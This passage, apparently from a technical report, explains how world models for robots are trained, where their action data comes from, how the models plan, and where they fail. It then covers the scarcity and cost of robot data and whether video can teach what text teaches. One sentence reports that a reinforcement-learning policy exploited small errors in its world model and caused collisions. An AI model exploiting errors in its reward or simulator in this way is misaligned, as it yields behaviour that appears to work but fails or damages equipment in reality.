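This loss produces blurry predictions when the future is uncertain. Suppose a white ball is equally likely to roll left or right across a black floor, so a pixel on the left will be white (1) half the time and black (0) otherwise. Predicting white gives a loss of 0 or 1, an average of 0.5, while predicting grey (0.5) always gives a loss of 0.25. The model therefore learns to draw a grey ball on both sides, which never happens. Most current video models avoid the blur with diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until one sharp, possible future remains.

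The pixel loss also gives every pixel the same weight, however little it matters. Suppose a person is folding a sheet of paper that covers 2% of the frame. If the prediction is wrong by 0.5 on every pixel of the paper, that adds 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005 to the loss. An error of only 0.07 across the rest of the frame adds almost as much. Training therefore gives about as much weight to small errors in the wallpaper and other surroundings as to large errors in the paper, the only thing the person is changing.

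### Predicting a representation

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, predicts a latent representation instead, which is the internal numerical summary a model makes of an input. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube. One network, the encoder, turns each small patch of video into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, receives the encoder's output for a clip with patches missing and predicts the numbers for those patches:

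latent loss = ‖P(E(x), m) − E′(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, and m marks the positions of the missing patches. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and E′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder whose output is the target for the prediction. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, taken only over the missing patches.

This helps because the encoder can omit unpredictable details. Assran and colleagues give the example of a tree, where the exact position of each leaf is unpredictable and rarely useful. A pixel loss penalises errors in every leaf, but an encoder that omits the leaves removes them from both the prediction and the target.

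This freedom also lets the encoder give identical numbers for every clip. The predictor would then always be right and the loss would be zero, but the numbers would contain no information about the video. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2's training discourages it in two ways. The parameters of E′ are a running average of the encoder's past parameters, so the answers change slowly. The algorithm also treats those answers as fixed at each step (a stop-gradient), so it can reduce the loss only by moving the predictions toward them.

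These measures work well in practice but don't make collapse impossible, because a constant output would still give a loss of zero. *Human-JEPA* (2026) found that continuing to train a model of this kind on footage of people can silently ruin its description of individual patches, because the answers drift. It addressed this by tying the answers to a frozen copy of the starting model. Mur-Labadia and colleagues released V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2, in March 2026 to improve the same patch-level descriptions. *LeVJEPA* (2026) offers video pretraining "without the heuristics", which suggests researchers still want a more principled safeguard.

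Other developers prevent collapse by making the model rebuild the picture from its representation. Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, first trains an encoder together with a decoder that turns the representation back into pixels. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) gives the loss as the average squared pixel error plus 0.2 times a measure of how different the original and rebuilt pictures look. A constant representation can't be decoded into different pictures, so collapse would increase this loss. A separate network then learns to predict the representations over time. Dreamer 4 therefore also predicts representations, but they have to retain details such as the leaves on trees so that the decoder can rebuild the picture.

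Latent prediction doesn't remove uncertainty about the future either. *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on a probabilistic variant of V-JEPA, points out that the original learns one fixed prediction for each clip. For the rolling ball, this would be a compromise between left and right rather than two possible futures.

Assran and colleagues used labels only to test what V-JEPA 2 had learned. They froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its output with labelled clips. It identified the movement correctly in 77.3% of clips from Something-Something, a dataset of people handling objects. In kitchen footage, its top five guesses included the action that would begin one second later 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Human choices also shaped the pretraining, because the team kept YouTube scenes that resembled existing collections of human activity, which raised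 average accuracy on six tests by 1.4 percentage points.

### Where the actions come from

A model trained on ordinary video can predict what people will probably do next. To control a robot, a model must also predict what would happen if the robot made a given movement, so its training data has to link each movement to its result.

The most direct source is a robot's own log. For V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that controls a robot, the team used less than 62 hours of clips from Droid, a public dataset in which people steered a robot arm remotely. The clips have four frames per second, and the action between two frames is a list of seven numbers: the changes in the hand's position (three), orientation (three) and gripper opening (one). The team froze the video encoder and trained a new predictor to predict the next representation from the current one and an action.

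Assran and colleagues call these clips unlabelled because they had no rewards, task descriptions or marks for success, but people still had to operate the arm for every clip. Failed attempts were useful because a world model can learn from a fumbled grasp that gripping a cup that way makes it slip, whereas a model that imitates demonstrations can learn to copy the mistake.

Most video has no log of movements. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, got around this by inferring latent actions, which are short numerical codes for what changed between two frames. An encoder receives both frames and produces a code of 32 numbers. A decoder then receives the earlier frame and the code, and has to rebuild the later frame. The loss is

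L = −log p(next frame | code, current frame) + β × KL

The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the next frame badly. The KL term grows as the code carries more information, and β sets the weight of that term. Because 32 numbers are far too few to hold a whole picture, the encoder has to use them for the change between the frames. In egocentric video, which is filmed by a camera worn on the body, that change is mostly the movement of the wearer's hands. The code can also include changes that the wearer did not cause, such as a door closing in the background.

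DreamDojo, from NVIDIA and several universities, learned from 44,711 hours of such footage with these codes in place of recorded actions. The team then trained it further on a smaller set of recordings from one robot, using that robot's real commands instead of the codes. In two tests on unfamiliar objects and movements, training with the codes gave 75% to 88% of the improvement that came from measuring people's hands with special gloves or a headset. Training on the same footage without actions gave 58% of that improvement in one test and made predictions slightly worse in the other. Even measuring hands reduced squared pixel error by only about 8% to 11% compared with using no human footage, so the differences between these methods are small.

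Dreamer 4 suggests that a model may need recorded actions for only a small part of its training video. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of contractors playing the video game Minecraft, and in one experiment they included the mouse and keyboard actions for only some of those hours. They scored its predictions on a scale from 0%, for a model trained with no actions, to 100%, for a model trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53% on one measure of picture accuracy and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it scored 85% and 100%. In a further test, the actions came only from the game's ordinary landscape, and the training video of two underground and otherworldly regions had none. The model still predicted those regions fairly well, scoring 76% and 80% on the same two measures.

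This is good evidence that a world model can get most of its knowledge from observation. Minecraft is a favourable case, though, because each key does the same thing in every region. A person's hand and a robot's gripper differ much more, so DreamDojo still needed recordings from each robot.

### Planning with predictions

With a world model that accepts actions, a robot can compare several plans before it moves. V-JEPA 2-AC starts from a goal image, a photograph of the scene as it should look at the end. The program encodes the current camera frame and the goal image, then proposes sequences of actions. For each sequence, the world model predicts the representation of the scene at the end, and the program measures how far it is from the goal:

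distance = ‖P(actions, current state) − E(goal image)‖₁

As a made-up example, suppose a representation has only two values. The current frame is (2, 6), the goal is (7, 1), and the program considers three sequences of two movements each.

| Candidate | Predicted end state | Distance to the goal (7, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then down | (1, 4) | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Right, then down | (6, 2) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
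| Right, then up | (6, 7) | 1 + 6 = 7 |

The program picks the second sequence but executes only the first movement, to the right. Suppose the model predicted that this would lead to (5, 6), but the arm moved less than expected and the next camera frame gives (4, 6). The program discards the rest of the plan, proposes new sequences from (4, 6), and repeats the process. Using a new camera frame each time stops mistakes in one prediction from carrying over to the next.

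A real V-JEPA 2 frame has about 360,000 values, and the program tries many more candidates. In one comparison, it sampled 800 actions, kept the best, sampled another 800 close to those, and continued for 10 rounds. This took 16 seconds per movement, while planning with Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that generates video, took four minutes with a tenth as many candidates. Each V-JEPA 2-AC prediction was therefore about 150 times faster, partly because the model produced no pictures and partly because it was smaller.

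Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. The model picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained on more than a million robot recordings to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Cosmos, which the team tried in one of the laboratories, never succeeded at this task.

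The gaps are large, but V-JEPA 2-AC had only 20 attempts per object. It succeeded less often at just grasping the cup (65%) than at grasping and moving it (80%), so luck clearly affected the exact figures.

People also made the task easier by supplying three goal images for each pick-and-place attempt: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The program switched from one image to the next after a fixed number of steps. The team tried different camera positions by hand until one worked. To clear a table this way, someone would have to show the robot a picture of the cleared table, and perhaps several of it partly cleared. The distance formula has no separate penalty for breaking a glass on the way.

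DreamDojo replaces the goal image with a learned score. In a test where a robot packed fruit into a bag, five versions of its control program each proposed actions, and DreamDojo predicted a short video of each proposal. Another network estimated from the video how long the robot would need to finish the current subtask, and the robot carried out the proposal with the shortest estimated time. With the more varied of two groups of control programs, this method raised the success rate by 17% over the best program alone and nearly doubled it compared with picking proposals at random. The scoring network had learned from recordings with text annotations that marked where each subtask ended, so this part of the system depended on labels.

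### Practising inside a world model

Planning takes time at every step. A developer can instead train a policy, a network that picks an action immediately, by letting it practice inside the world model. This is how Dreamer 4 learned to look for diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

After training the world model, Hafner and colleagues added outputs that predict the contractors' actions and the reward for a given task. The policy then practices inside the world model, starting from a moment in a recorded game. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next frame, and the cycle repeats. The reward output scores the result, and reinforcement learning uses that score to train the policy. The policy does not play the real game until the final test.

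Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games. That rate is low, but no earlier agent had found any by learning only from recordings. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step toward diamonds, in 29% of games, while a policy based on Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model did so in 11%. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the previous version of Dreamer found diamonds without human play, but it practised in the game itself for up to 100 million steps. A robot could not practise that much in a kitchen without breaking many things.

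Dreamer 4 relied more on people because it did not practice in the real game. The contractors supplied the 2,541 hours of play, and the researchers used the dataset's record of game events to define 20 tasks with rewards, such as obtaining a particular item. During the test, they gave the agent these tasks in a fixed order that led toward diamonds, so it did not have to discover that it needed an iron pickaxe first.

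### Sensors without cameras

Some recordings contain no images. *Robotic World Model*, a system from ETH Zurich, predicts a walking robot's future sensor readings. For the four-legged ANYmal D, these are 45 numbers, 50 times a second, that give its speed and rotation, the direction of gravity, and the position, speed and torque of each joint. The model also predicts when the robot's knees and feet will touch something.

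Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, gave the model the last 32 readings, or 0.64 seconds, and had it predict the next eight. After the first prediction, it had to use its own output as input for the second, and so on. The loss adds up the errors over all the steps:

loss = (1/N) × Σ αᵏ × (error in readings + error in contacts, k steps ahead)

N is 8, and α can make later steps count less, but the team set it to 1 so that all steps counted equally. A model that always receives the true last reading during training never has to recover from its own mistakes. In the ETH tests, models trained that way drifted much further from the truth over long predictions.

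The team then trained a policy inside the model and ran it, without further training, on a real ANYmal D and a Unitree G1 humanoid. Both robots followed commands to walk at a given speed and kept their balance when pushed. The policy scored 0.90 for following commands, the same as a policy trained directly in a physics simulator. The world model had learned from 6 million simulated steps, equal to about 33 hours of walking, while the other policy used 250 million steps, or about 58 days. Training still took longer with the world model, 55 minutes compared with 10, so the method makes most sense where no fast, accurate simulator exists.

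Nobody labelled these recordings, but people programmed the physics of the simulator that produced them and wrote the reward by hand. The reward had 12 separately weighted terms, including a bonus for matching the commanded speed and penalties for jerky movements and tilting. Two of the weights were zero for ANYmal D and one was zero for the humanoid, so someone had decided what good walking meant for each robot.

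Google's models of wearable-sensor data need even less from people. *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024) reports training on up to 40 million hours of recordings from more than 165,000 people, an average of about 10 days each. A developer can use the same method as with video, for example by hiding an hour of heart-rate readings and training the model to predict them from the wearer's movements. The researchers found that more data, larger models and more computing power all improved the results. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) reports that a later model's performance had still not levelled off. It also reports that privacy and technical differences make this data hard to pool, so developers can't just collect it from the web.

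The wearers supplied data by going about their lives, but their recordings contain no list of actions with known results. A model could learn from them that a person's heart usually beats faster on the stairs, but it would need other data to predict what a new medicine would do.

### Where predictions go wrong

A small error in one prediction becomes part of the input for the next. If each step preserved 98% of the previous step's accuracy, the model would retain 72% of its accuracy after 16 steps and 13% after 100. Real errors don't follow such a regular pattern, but every system that predicts several steps ahead has some version of this problem.

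V-JEPA 2-AC becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. The number of possible plans also multiplies with each step, so 10 choices per step give 100,000 five-step plans. People therefore had to break the pick-and-place task into stages, each with its own photograph.

Dreamer 4 is limited by its memory, because its predictions use only the last 9.6 seconds. When a person played inside the world model, it simulated 14 of 16 tasks correctly, such as building a wall or riding a boat, while the best earlier model managed five. But items in the player's inventory sometimes became unclear or changed over time.

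A video can also look stable while drifting from what really happened. DreamDojo's fast version can run for a minute, and Gao and colleagues report only minor degradation compared with the slower original. Yet in one-minute tests, a typical pixel differed from the real recording by about 22% of the full brightness range, compared with 9% to 12% in shorter tests on other recordings. Small shifts in position could explain part of that gap, since they raise pixel error a great deal but matter little to a viewer.

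Errors are more dangerous when they make the robot look more reliable than it is. DreamDojo ranked versions of the fruit-packing program almost exactly as real trials did, with a correlation of 0.995, but it overestimated how often they succeeded because it rarely reproduced subtle failures. A developer could therefore use it to choose between two control programs, but not to decide whether either is reliable enough for a customer.

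Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it favours actions that the world model wrongly predicts will work. When Li and colleagues kept training a policy and the world model together, the policy exploited small errors in the model and caused more than 20 failures on average. They ran this test in simulation because the same collisions could have damaged a real robot.

More data may not fix the most important errors. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained world models on 300 to 30,000 hours of first-person footage from about 14,000 people. They started from Cosmos 3, a 2026 successor to the NVIDIA video model that Meta had tested. The models predicted 1.6 seconds of footage from one frame and a record of the person's movements. The researchers scored how well the predicted hands and objects overlapped with the real ones,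 with 1 being a perfect match.

As the data increased, the score for hands approached about 0.81, while the score for the objects people were handling levelled off toward about 0.57. Because the tracking was imperfect, even a perfect prediction would score only about 0.9. In one example, the predicted hands were almost exactly in the right place, but the paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout.

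Those object scores come from models that also received a drawing of the person's arm and hand positions in each frame. With these drawings, training on 300 hours of footage made hands as accurate as training on about 15,000 hours did without them. Using a hundred times more footage from there improved the object score by only 0.09. Making the model four times larger raised the estimated limit on the object score by 0.034. At that rate, the model would have to be about 4,000 times larger again for objects to score as well as hands.

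The results partly support the argument that pixel losses give too little weight to small objects. Dong and colleagues gave more weight to errors around the hands and handled objects, which made almost no difference. Adding more noise to those regions during training helped a little, because the model could no longer copy their appearance from nearby frames. Together, the two changes raised the object score from 0.513 to 0.532 with 10,000 hours of footage. The low weight on objects is therefore only part of the problem. A single frame doesn't show how heavy or slippery an object is, and the hand usually hides the point of contact.

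The estimated limits assume that the curves continue unchanged beyond 30,000 hours. The smaller datasets also received less training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of more footage and more computing. Larger projects have already passed that range. Being-H0.7 used 200,000 hours of video, and the company Dyna Robotics reports a scaling study of a million hours for its Dyna-2. Their published evidence mainly measures how well the models predict actions, which could keep improving while predictions about objects stay poor. Dong and colleagues also could not test models like V-JEPA 2, which predict representations, because their measure needs a picture to compare. We therefore don't yet know whether such models would handle the folded paper better.

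## Is there enough robot data, and how much human work goes into it?

Yann LeCun and Ken Goldberg have each compared the data used to train language models with data about the physical world, and they reach different conclusions because they count different things. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, counts bytes of vision and argues that a four-year-old has already seen as much data as the largest language models have read. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots are 100,000 years short of data. He counts hours of video recorded together with a robot's movements, which are far scarcer. Both calculations are reasonable as rough estimates.

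### Bytes and years

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. LeCun puts the optic nerve's capacity at about a megabyte a second, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. At that rate the child has taken in about 58 trillion bytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100 trillion. He gives the same figure for all the text on the internet, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) notes an earlier version of this comparison, in which the child had seen 50 times as much data as the largest models had read. LeCun has since cut his estimate of the child's data rate twentyfold and raised his estimate of the amount of text tenfold, so the child no longer has a lead.

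Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, a *Science Robotics* editorial, measured the gap between robot data and vision-language data in years. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many operators and robots had collected in under a year. At that pace, robot data would take about 100,000 years to catch up.

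Llama 3's training set gives a similar figure. Its 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take a person about 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. That is 750 times as long as it would take to watch the million hours of video that Dyna Robotics reports for Dyna-2, which last 114 years. But the video is 60 times larger in bytes, because it comes to 3,600 terabytes at LeCun's megabyte a second, while the text takes up 60 terabytes at four bytes per token.

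Neither bytes nor hours measure how much a model can learn. If a camera films a table for an hour and a glass falls off at the end, nearly all the bytes repeat the previous frame. The sentence "the glass fell and broke" describes the event in 24 bytes but leaves out how fast the glass fell and how firmly a gripper should have held it. An hour of a robot arm standing idle also counts as much as an hour of work. LeCun regards the repetition in video as useful for self-supervised learning, but he concedes in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text.

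A child also sees the results of her own movements. LeCun gives the example of babies throwing toys from a high chair to watch them fall. Most video has no record of movements, which accounts for most of Goldberg's gap. Goldberg estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, over a third of his figure for text and images. But researchers can't yet extract hand and object movements from it precisely enough for a robot.

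### Where the recordings come from

Teleoperation gives the most exact record, because a computer logs every command the operator sends. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists 350 hours for DROID, the dataset that V-JEPA 2-AC learned from. Open X-Embodiment, which pools 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, has 2,000 to 3,000 hours. *HumanScale* estimates that all public robot data totals about 20,000 hours, or a little over two years of continuous recording.

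Fifty people took 12 months to collect DROID's roughly 350 hours of recordings, or about seven hours each. Egocentric-100K, a dataset of first-person video, also averages about seven hours per person, but its 14,228 factory workers wore cameras while doing their jobs, so seven hours was about one shift. The footage is much cheaper because they would have done the work anyway, but it contains no robot commands.

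Ma and colleagues put the cost of ALOHA, a low-cost teleoperation station, at about $20,000. Wages probably cost more than equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator earns $30 an hour, half of that time produces usable recordings, and a station lasts for 2,000 recorded hours. Each recorded hour then costs $60 in wages and $10 in equipment. Matching the 86,000 years of Llama 3's text would take 750 million recorded hours and cost about $53 billion, only about 7% of the capital spending that the four biggest cloud and internet companies planned for 2026. But it would also take 750,000 operators working full time for a year, and enough different homes, objects and tasks to avoid repetitive recordings.

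Some companies have grown their collections much faster than Goldberg's calculation assumes. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* said that robotics was no longer limited by data. The company reported 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots working in homes, warehouses and workplaces, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week, and charted this total beside large robotics datasets. But five months later, Generalist said that its base models had used no robot data. People had made the recordings with low-cost wearable devices. By then the total had passed 500,000 hours, or 57 years.

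If Generalist collected 10,000 hours of robot data a week, it would still need about 1,400 years to match the hours a person would take to read Llama 3's training text. If its weekly rate doubled every year, it would need between 10 and 11 years. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years therefore describes the gap in 2025 well but is a poor forecast of when it will close.

Simulation takes little human work once someone has built the simulator. *Ego2Robot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 6,565 hours of "robot data", more than half of it from a simulator. Goldberg says simulation works well for walking and flying but is unreliable for handling objects, because friction and tiny changes of shape are hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

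Robots that already do paid work are another source of data. Goldberg, who co-founded Ambi Robotics, reports that its machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one year in his calculation, but nearly all of it shows the same task. Waymo's taxis also record large amounts of data, though a machine can mostly learn from driving data how to avoid touching things. Goldberg recommends Ambi's method of combining learned models with conventional engineering so that robots can start working and collecting data sooner. According to The Robot Report, roboticists are divided over whether more data or more engineering will get robots to work.

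| Source | Example | Hours | Main cost | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robots | DROID | 350 | Operators' time | Variety of places and tasks |
| Devices worn by people | Generalist | Over 500,000 (company's count) | Wearers' time | The robot's own body |
| First-person video | Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Processing the footage | Robot commands and forces |
| Simulation | InternData | 3,650 | Building the simulator | Accurate contact and friction |
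| Robots at work | Ambi's package sorters | About 193,000 | Building robots good enough to earn money | Variety of tasks |
| Vehicle logs | Waymo's taxis | No figure from Goldberg | Vehicles and remote staff | Handling objects |

### Turning a hand into a gripper

Developers can try to add the missing commands to human video afterwards. DreamDojo did this with latent actions. Wang and colleagues instead convert the footage into something that looks like a robot's own recording. They turned about 1,940 hours of first-person video into 18,561 hours of robot-format data.

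Their program first finds 21 points on each hand in every frame. Some footage, such as *EgoDex* (2025), already has these positions, because the wearers' headsets measured them. For other footage, a model estimates them from the picture. The program then reduces the hand to a gripper with two jaws. The thumb becomes one jaw, and a blend of two fingertips becomes the other:

second jaw = 0.7 × index fingertip + 0.3 × middle fingertip

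Suppose a hand holds a glass with the index fingertip 6 cm from the thumb and the middle fingertip 7 cm from it on the same line. The gripper then opens to 6.3 cm, the distance from the thumb to the second jaw, and its centre lies halfway between the jaws. The wrist's position helps set the gripper's angle. The program smooths the resulting path and slows it by a factor of 1.7 to 4, because people move much faster than teleoperated robots.

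Next, the program finds the person's arm in the picture, erases it and fills in the background. The footage doesn't show where a robot's base would be, so the program searches a grid of up to 11,025 base positions and angles for one that lets the arm follow the path. It then calculates the joint angles for each frame, draws the robot from the camera's viewpoint and pastes it into the scene. Objects closer to the camera than the gripper hide it from view.

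Finally, filters remove clips in which the arm collides with itself, can't follow the path or jumps suddenly. A vision-language model also discards clips that don't match their written descriptions. The program repeats the process for 15 robot arms, leaving about 1,237 hours for each and 18,561 hours in total. The conversion therefore reduced human activity by a third, and the total grew only because each surviving clip appears 15 times, each time with a different arm.

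The extra copies helped little. In a simulated test with varied backgrounds, lighting and clutter, models pretrained only on the original footage succeeded 28.1% of the time. Converting the footage for one arm raised the success rate to 31.7%, and using all 15 arms raised it to 33.5%. Adding the original footage back in helped more, raising the rate to 37.3%.

Pasting a robot over the person's arm can also make an impossible action look successful, because the glass still moves as it did in the person's hand, even if a real gripper would have dropped it. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) warns that erasing the arm can alter the object or the point of contact, the parts of the image that matter most for training the robot. Replacing the hand with a two-jaw gripper also loses most of what the fingers did.

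### Does more data make better robots?

Generalist reports that its model's errors in predicting movements fall along a power law:

error = (Dc / D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, and Dc and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by 21%, and another tenfold increase would cut the remaining error by 21%. More data reduced the error in all 16 sets of tasks the company tested, but models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve.

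These are company claims, as are the results for GEN-1. Generalist says that GEN-1 succeeded in 99% of attempts on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version without pretraining. Those averages match the results for just three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 had better training methods as well as more data, so its lead over GEN-0 doesn't show how much the extra data helped. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 fell short of 99% on some other tasks.

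NVIDIA's EgoScale is better documented. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained versions of a model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video, then trained each on demonstrations of five tasks, such as sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score for completing the tasks, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. Each doubling of the video therefore added nearly 0.1. The error in predicting people's hand movements followed

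loss = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible. D is probably in thousands of hours, which would make the error fall from 0.024 to 0.015. Even so, the predicted error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) raises the question of how much of the gain depends on the robot's unusually human-like hand, which has 22 movable joints. Pretraining also helped a robot with a three-fingered hand, though only on two tasks.

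Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data. They then trained both on the same robot demonstrations and measured how well they predicted a robot's movements. On unfamiliar tasks, the human-video model had an error of 0.0204, compared with 0.0254 for the other. More robot data brought no consistent improvement on those tasks. Human video is probably more useful per hour because people work faster and in more varied places. In 100-hour sets of each, the video contained about 45,000 separate actions and the robot data about 8,000.

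The paper's real-robot trials compared the video-trained model with one that had neither kind of pretraining. The video-trained model's success rates were 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher, which the abstract wrongly presents as a comparison with robot data. *HumanEgo* (2026) does compare the two sources, with 30 minutes of human video giving a 95% task success rate and 30 minutes of teleoperation giving 65%. That test was small, and the method was built to learn from human video.

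The Ego2Robot results suggest the opposite. On the varied simulated test, a model pretrained on robot data alone scored 50.9%, compared with 37.3% for the best version without robot data. The comparison gives robot data an advantage, because much of that data also came from simulation. An equal mixture of converted video and robot data did best, at 53.5%, and raised success with unfamiliar objects from 29% to 40%. Human video seems most useful for exposing the model to variety, while robot data teaches it to control a particular machine.

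All of these systems except *HumanEgo*, which reached its 95% without any teleoperation, needed robot demonstrations. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. Zheng and colleagues taught a robot to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration, with 88% success, but they also used 100 human demonstrations of the same task and an earlier round of matched human and robot recordings.

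### The people behind the sensors

Those matched recordings covered 344 tabletop tasks, with about 30 human attempts and five robot attempts at each. That comes to roughly 10,300 human recordings and 1,700 robot recordings. The robot recordings total only four hours, or about eight seconds each. Someone has to put everything back in place before the next attempt. If that takes 20 seconds, an operator spends more than twice as long resetting the table as recording. Zheng and colleagues thank 13 robot operators by name.

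Recording human video can also take deliberate work. *λ0* (2026) describes collectors who carried, tidied and cleaned things in everyday places while wearing a neck camera, a headset and body trackers. They recorded 500 hours in 32,993 episodes averaging less than a minute each. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), more than 600 people performed 65,400 episodes at kitchens, desks and tool benches. Generalist would need at least 330 people recording 30 hours each to collect 10,000 hours a week.

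These recordings are both sensor readings and demonstrations. People don't have to describe the task in words, but they still have to perform it, often at a developer's request.

People or models also have to judge the results. *Ego Guidance* (2026) describes filtering DROID to keep only successful attempts with movement and valid instructions, which left 230 hours, or about two thirds of the dataset. NVIDIA's testers graded each attempt against a written scale, and in one test they deducted 0.1 points for a messy fold. Wang and colleagues had a model do much of the annotators' work, writing descriptions for long videos and checking the converted clips. Robots at work also need help. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and Waymo's taxis contact remote staff when they encounter something unfamiliar.

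### Who owns the recordings

Most robot data is private. Ma and colleagues estimate that a single lab can hold about as much robot data as the whole public supply. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, for example, trained its π0 model on more than 10,000 hours of its own robot data. Generalist reports a collection 25 times larger than all the public robot data Ma and colleagues counted, though its data comes from people rather than robots.

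Developers have to commission most robot data, so a rival with enough money can make its own, whereas using existing office emails requires their owner's permission. The rival also has to learn which recordings are worth making. Generalist found that quality and variety mattered more than volume, and it compares its outside suppliers by training models on each one's data. Combining two types of recording from one supplier gave about 3% more prediction error than using either type alone, though the mixture did better on a second measure.

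Some useful robot data is never saved. Goldberg says thousands of industrial robots work around the clock and their owners keep little of the data, partly because the robots repeat the same few movements. Homes offer far more variety, but a camera there also records visitors and family members who never agreed to take part.

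## Can physical data teach what human text teaches?

Language models can do algebra, summarise court judgments and guess why a customer is annoyed, and they learned most of this from human writing. To replace that writing, recordings of the physical world would have to teach these things too. Yann LeCun has said he focused on video because he believes a system that masters video can master everything. Sergey Levine, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, has given a good reason to doubt this.

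### LeCun's case against text

In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), Browning and LeCun argue that every way of recording knowledge leaves something out. Language is good at naming separate things and the relations between them, but poor at conveying irregular shapes, motion and skilled movement. Someone who reads a musical score hasn't heard the music, and still can't play it. People can understand such an incomplete record because they already know the world it describes. Someone who reads "the box was in the pen" thinks of a playpen because she knows how big boxes are. Browning and LeCun conclude that a model trained only on text will always have a shallow understanding.

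Researchers at Meta and New York University made a similar argument in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), according to The Decoder. They compared language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall, and argued that the models have learned to describe the shadows without seeing the objects that cast them.

Some of the 2022 evidence is now outdated. Browning and LeCun wrote that a language model could explain long division without being able to do it, but later models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero could solve most of the problems in a school mathematics competition. LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and programming. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models do well in those fields because the reasoning largely consists of manipulating symbols. The exception is large, since it could also cover much of law and accounting. LeCun would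 probably reply that those fields also need common sense and planning, which he thinks language models lack.

The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* describes an opposing theory that language models build a model of the world to predict text well. But people rarely write down what everyone can see, and language models that also accept pictures often fail to estimate simple distances.

LeCun also proposes how a model could get from video to abstract ideas. In his conversation with Manyika, he gives the example of planets that sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. Astronomers found this much easier to predict once they put the Sun at the centre. LeCun wants an encoder to find such simpler descriptions by discarding details it can't predict. Higher levels would discard more detail and predict further ahead, much as scientists move from atoms to cells to societies.

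The astronomers, however, worked from written tables, geometry and one another's arguments as well as the sky. LeCun's comparison between a language model and a four-year-old has the same weakness, because a child who has taken in all those bytes of vision still can't do algebra, which she will learn from books and from people who talk to her. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist, points out that young children and animals learn quickly and robustly without language. This is good evidence that much of intelligence doesn't depend on text, but not that a learner could acquire the rest by watching more.

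### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun founded AMI Labs to build world models for factories, robots, wearable devices and healthcare. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that AMI had explored partnerships in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Outsiders therefore have to judge LeCun's approach mainly from research papers.

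People constantly reason about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In *Counterfactual World Models*, a preprint from November 2026, Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku asked how a model could do the same. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) gives their example of a boat that an unknown current pushes off course.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world model predicts a boat heading east will travel 10 km in an hour. The boat ends up 10 km east and 3 km south, so the current must have pushed it 3 km south. If the boat had headed north, the model would have predicted 10 km north, and the same current would have left it 7 km north. The calculation works because this current pushes the boat equally whichever way it heads. The researchers' method also depends on certain physical and mathematical conditions.

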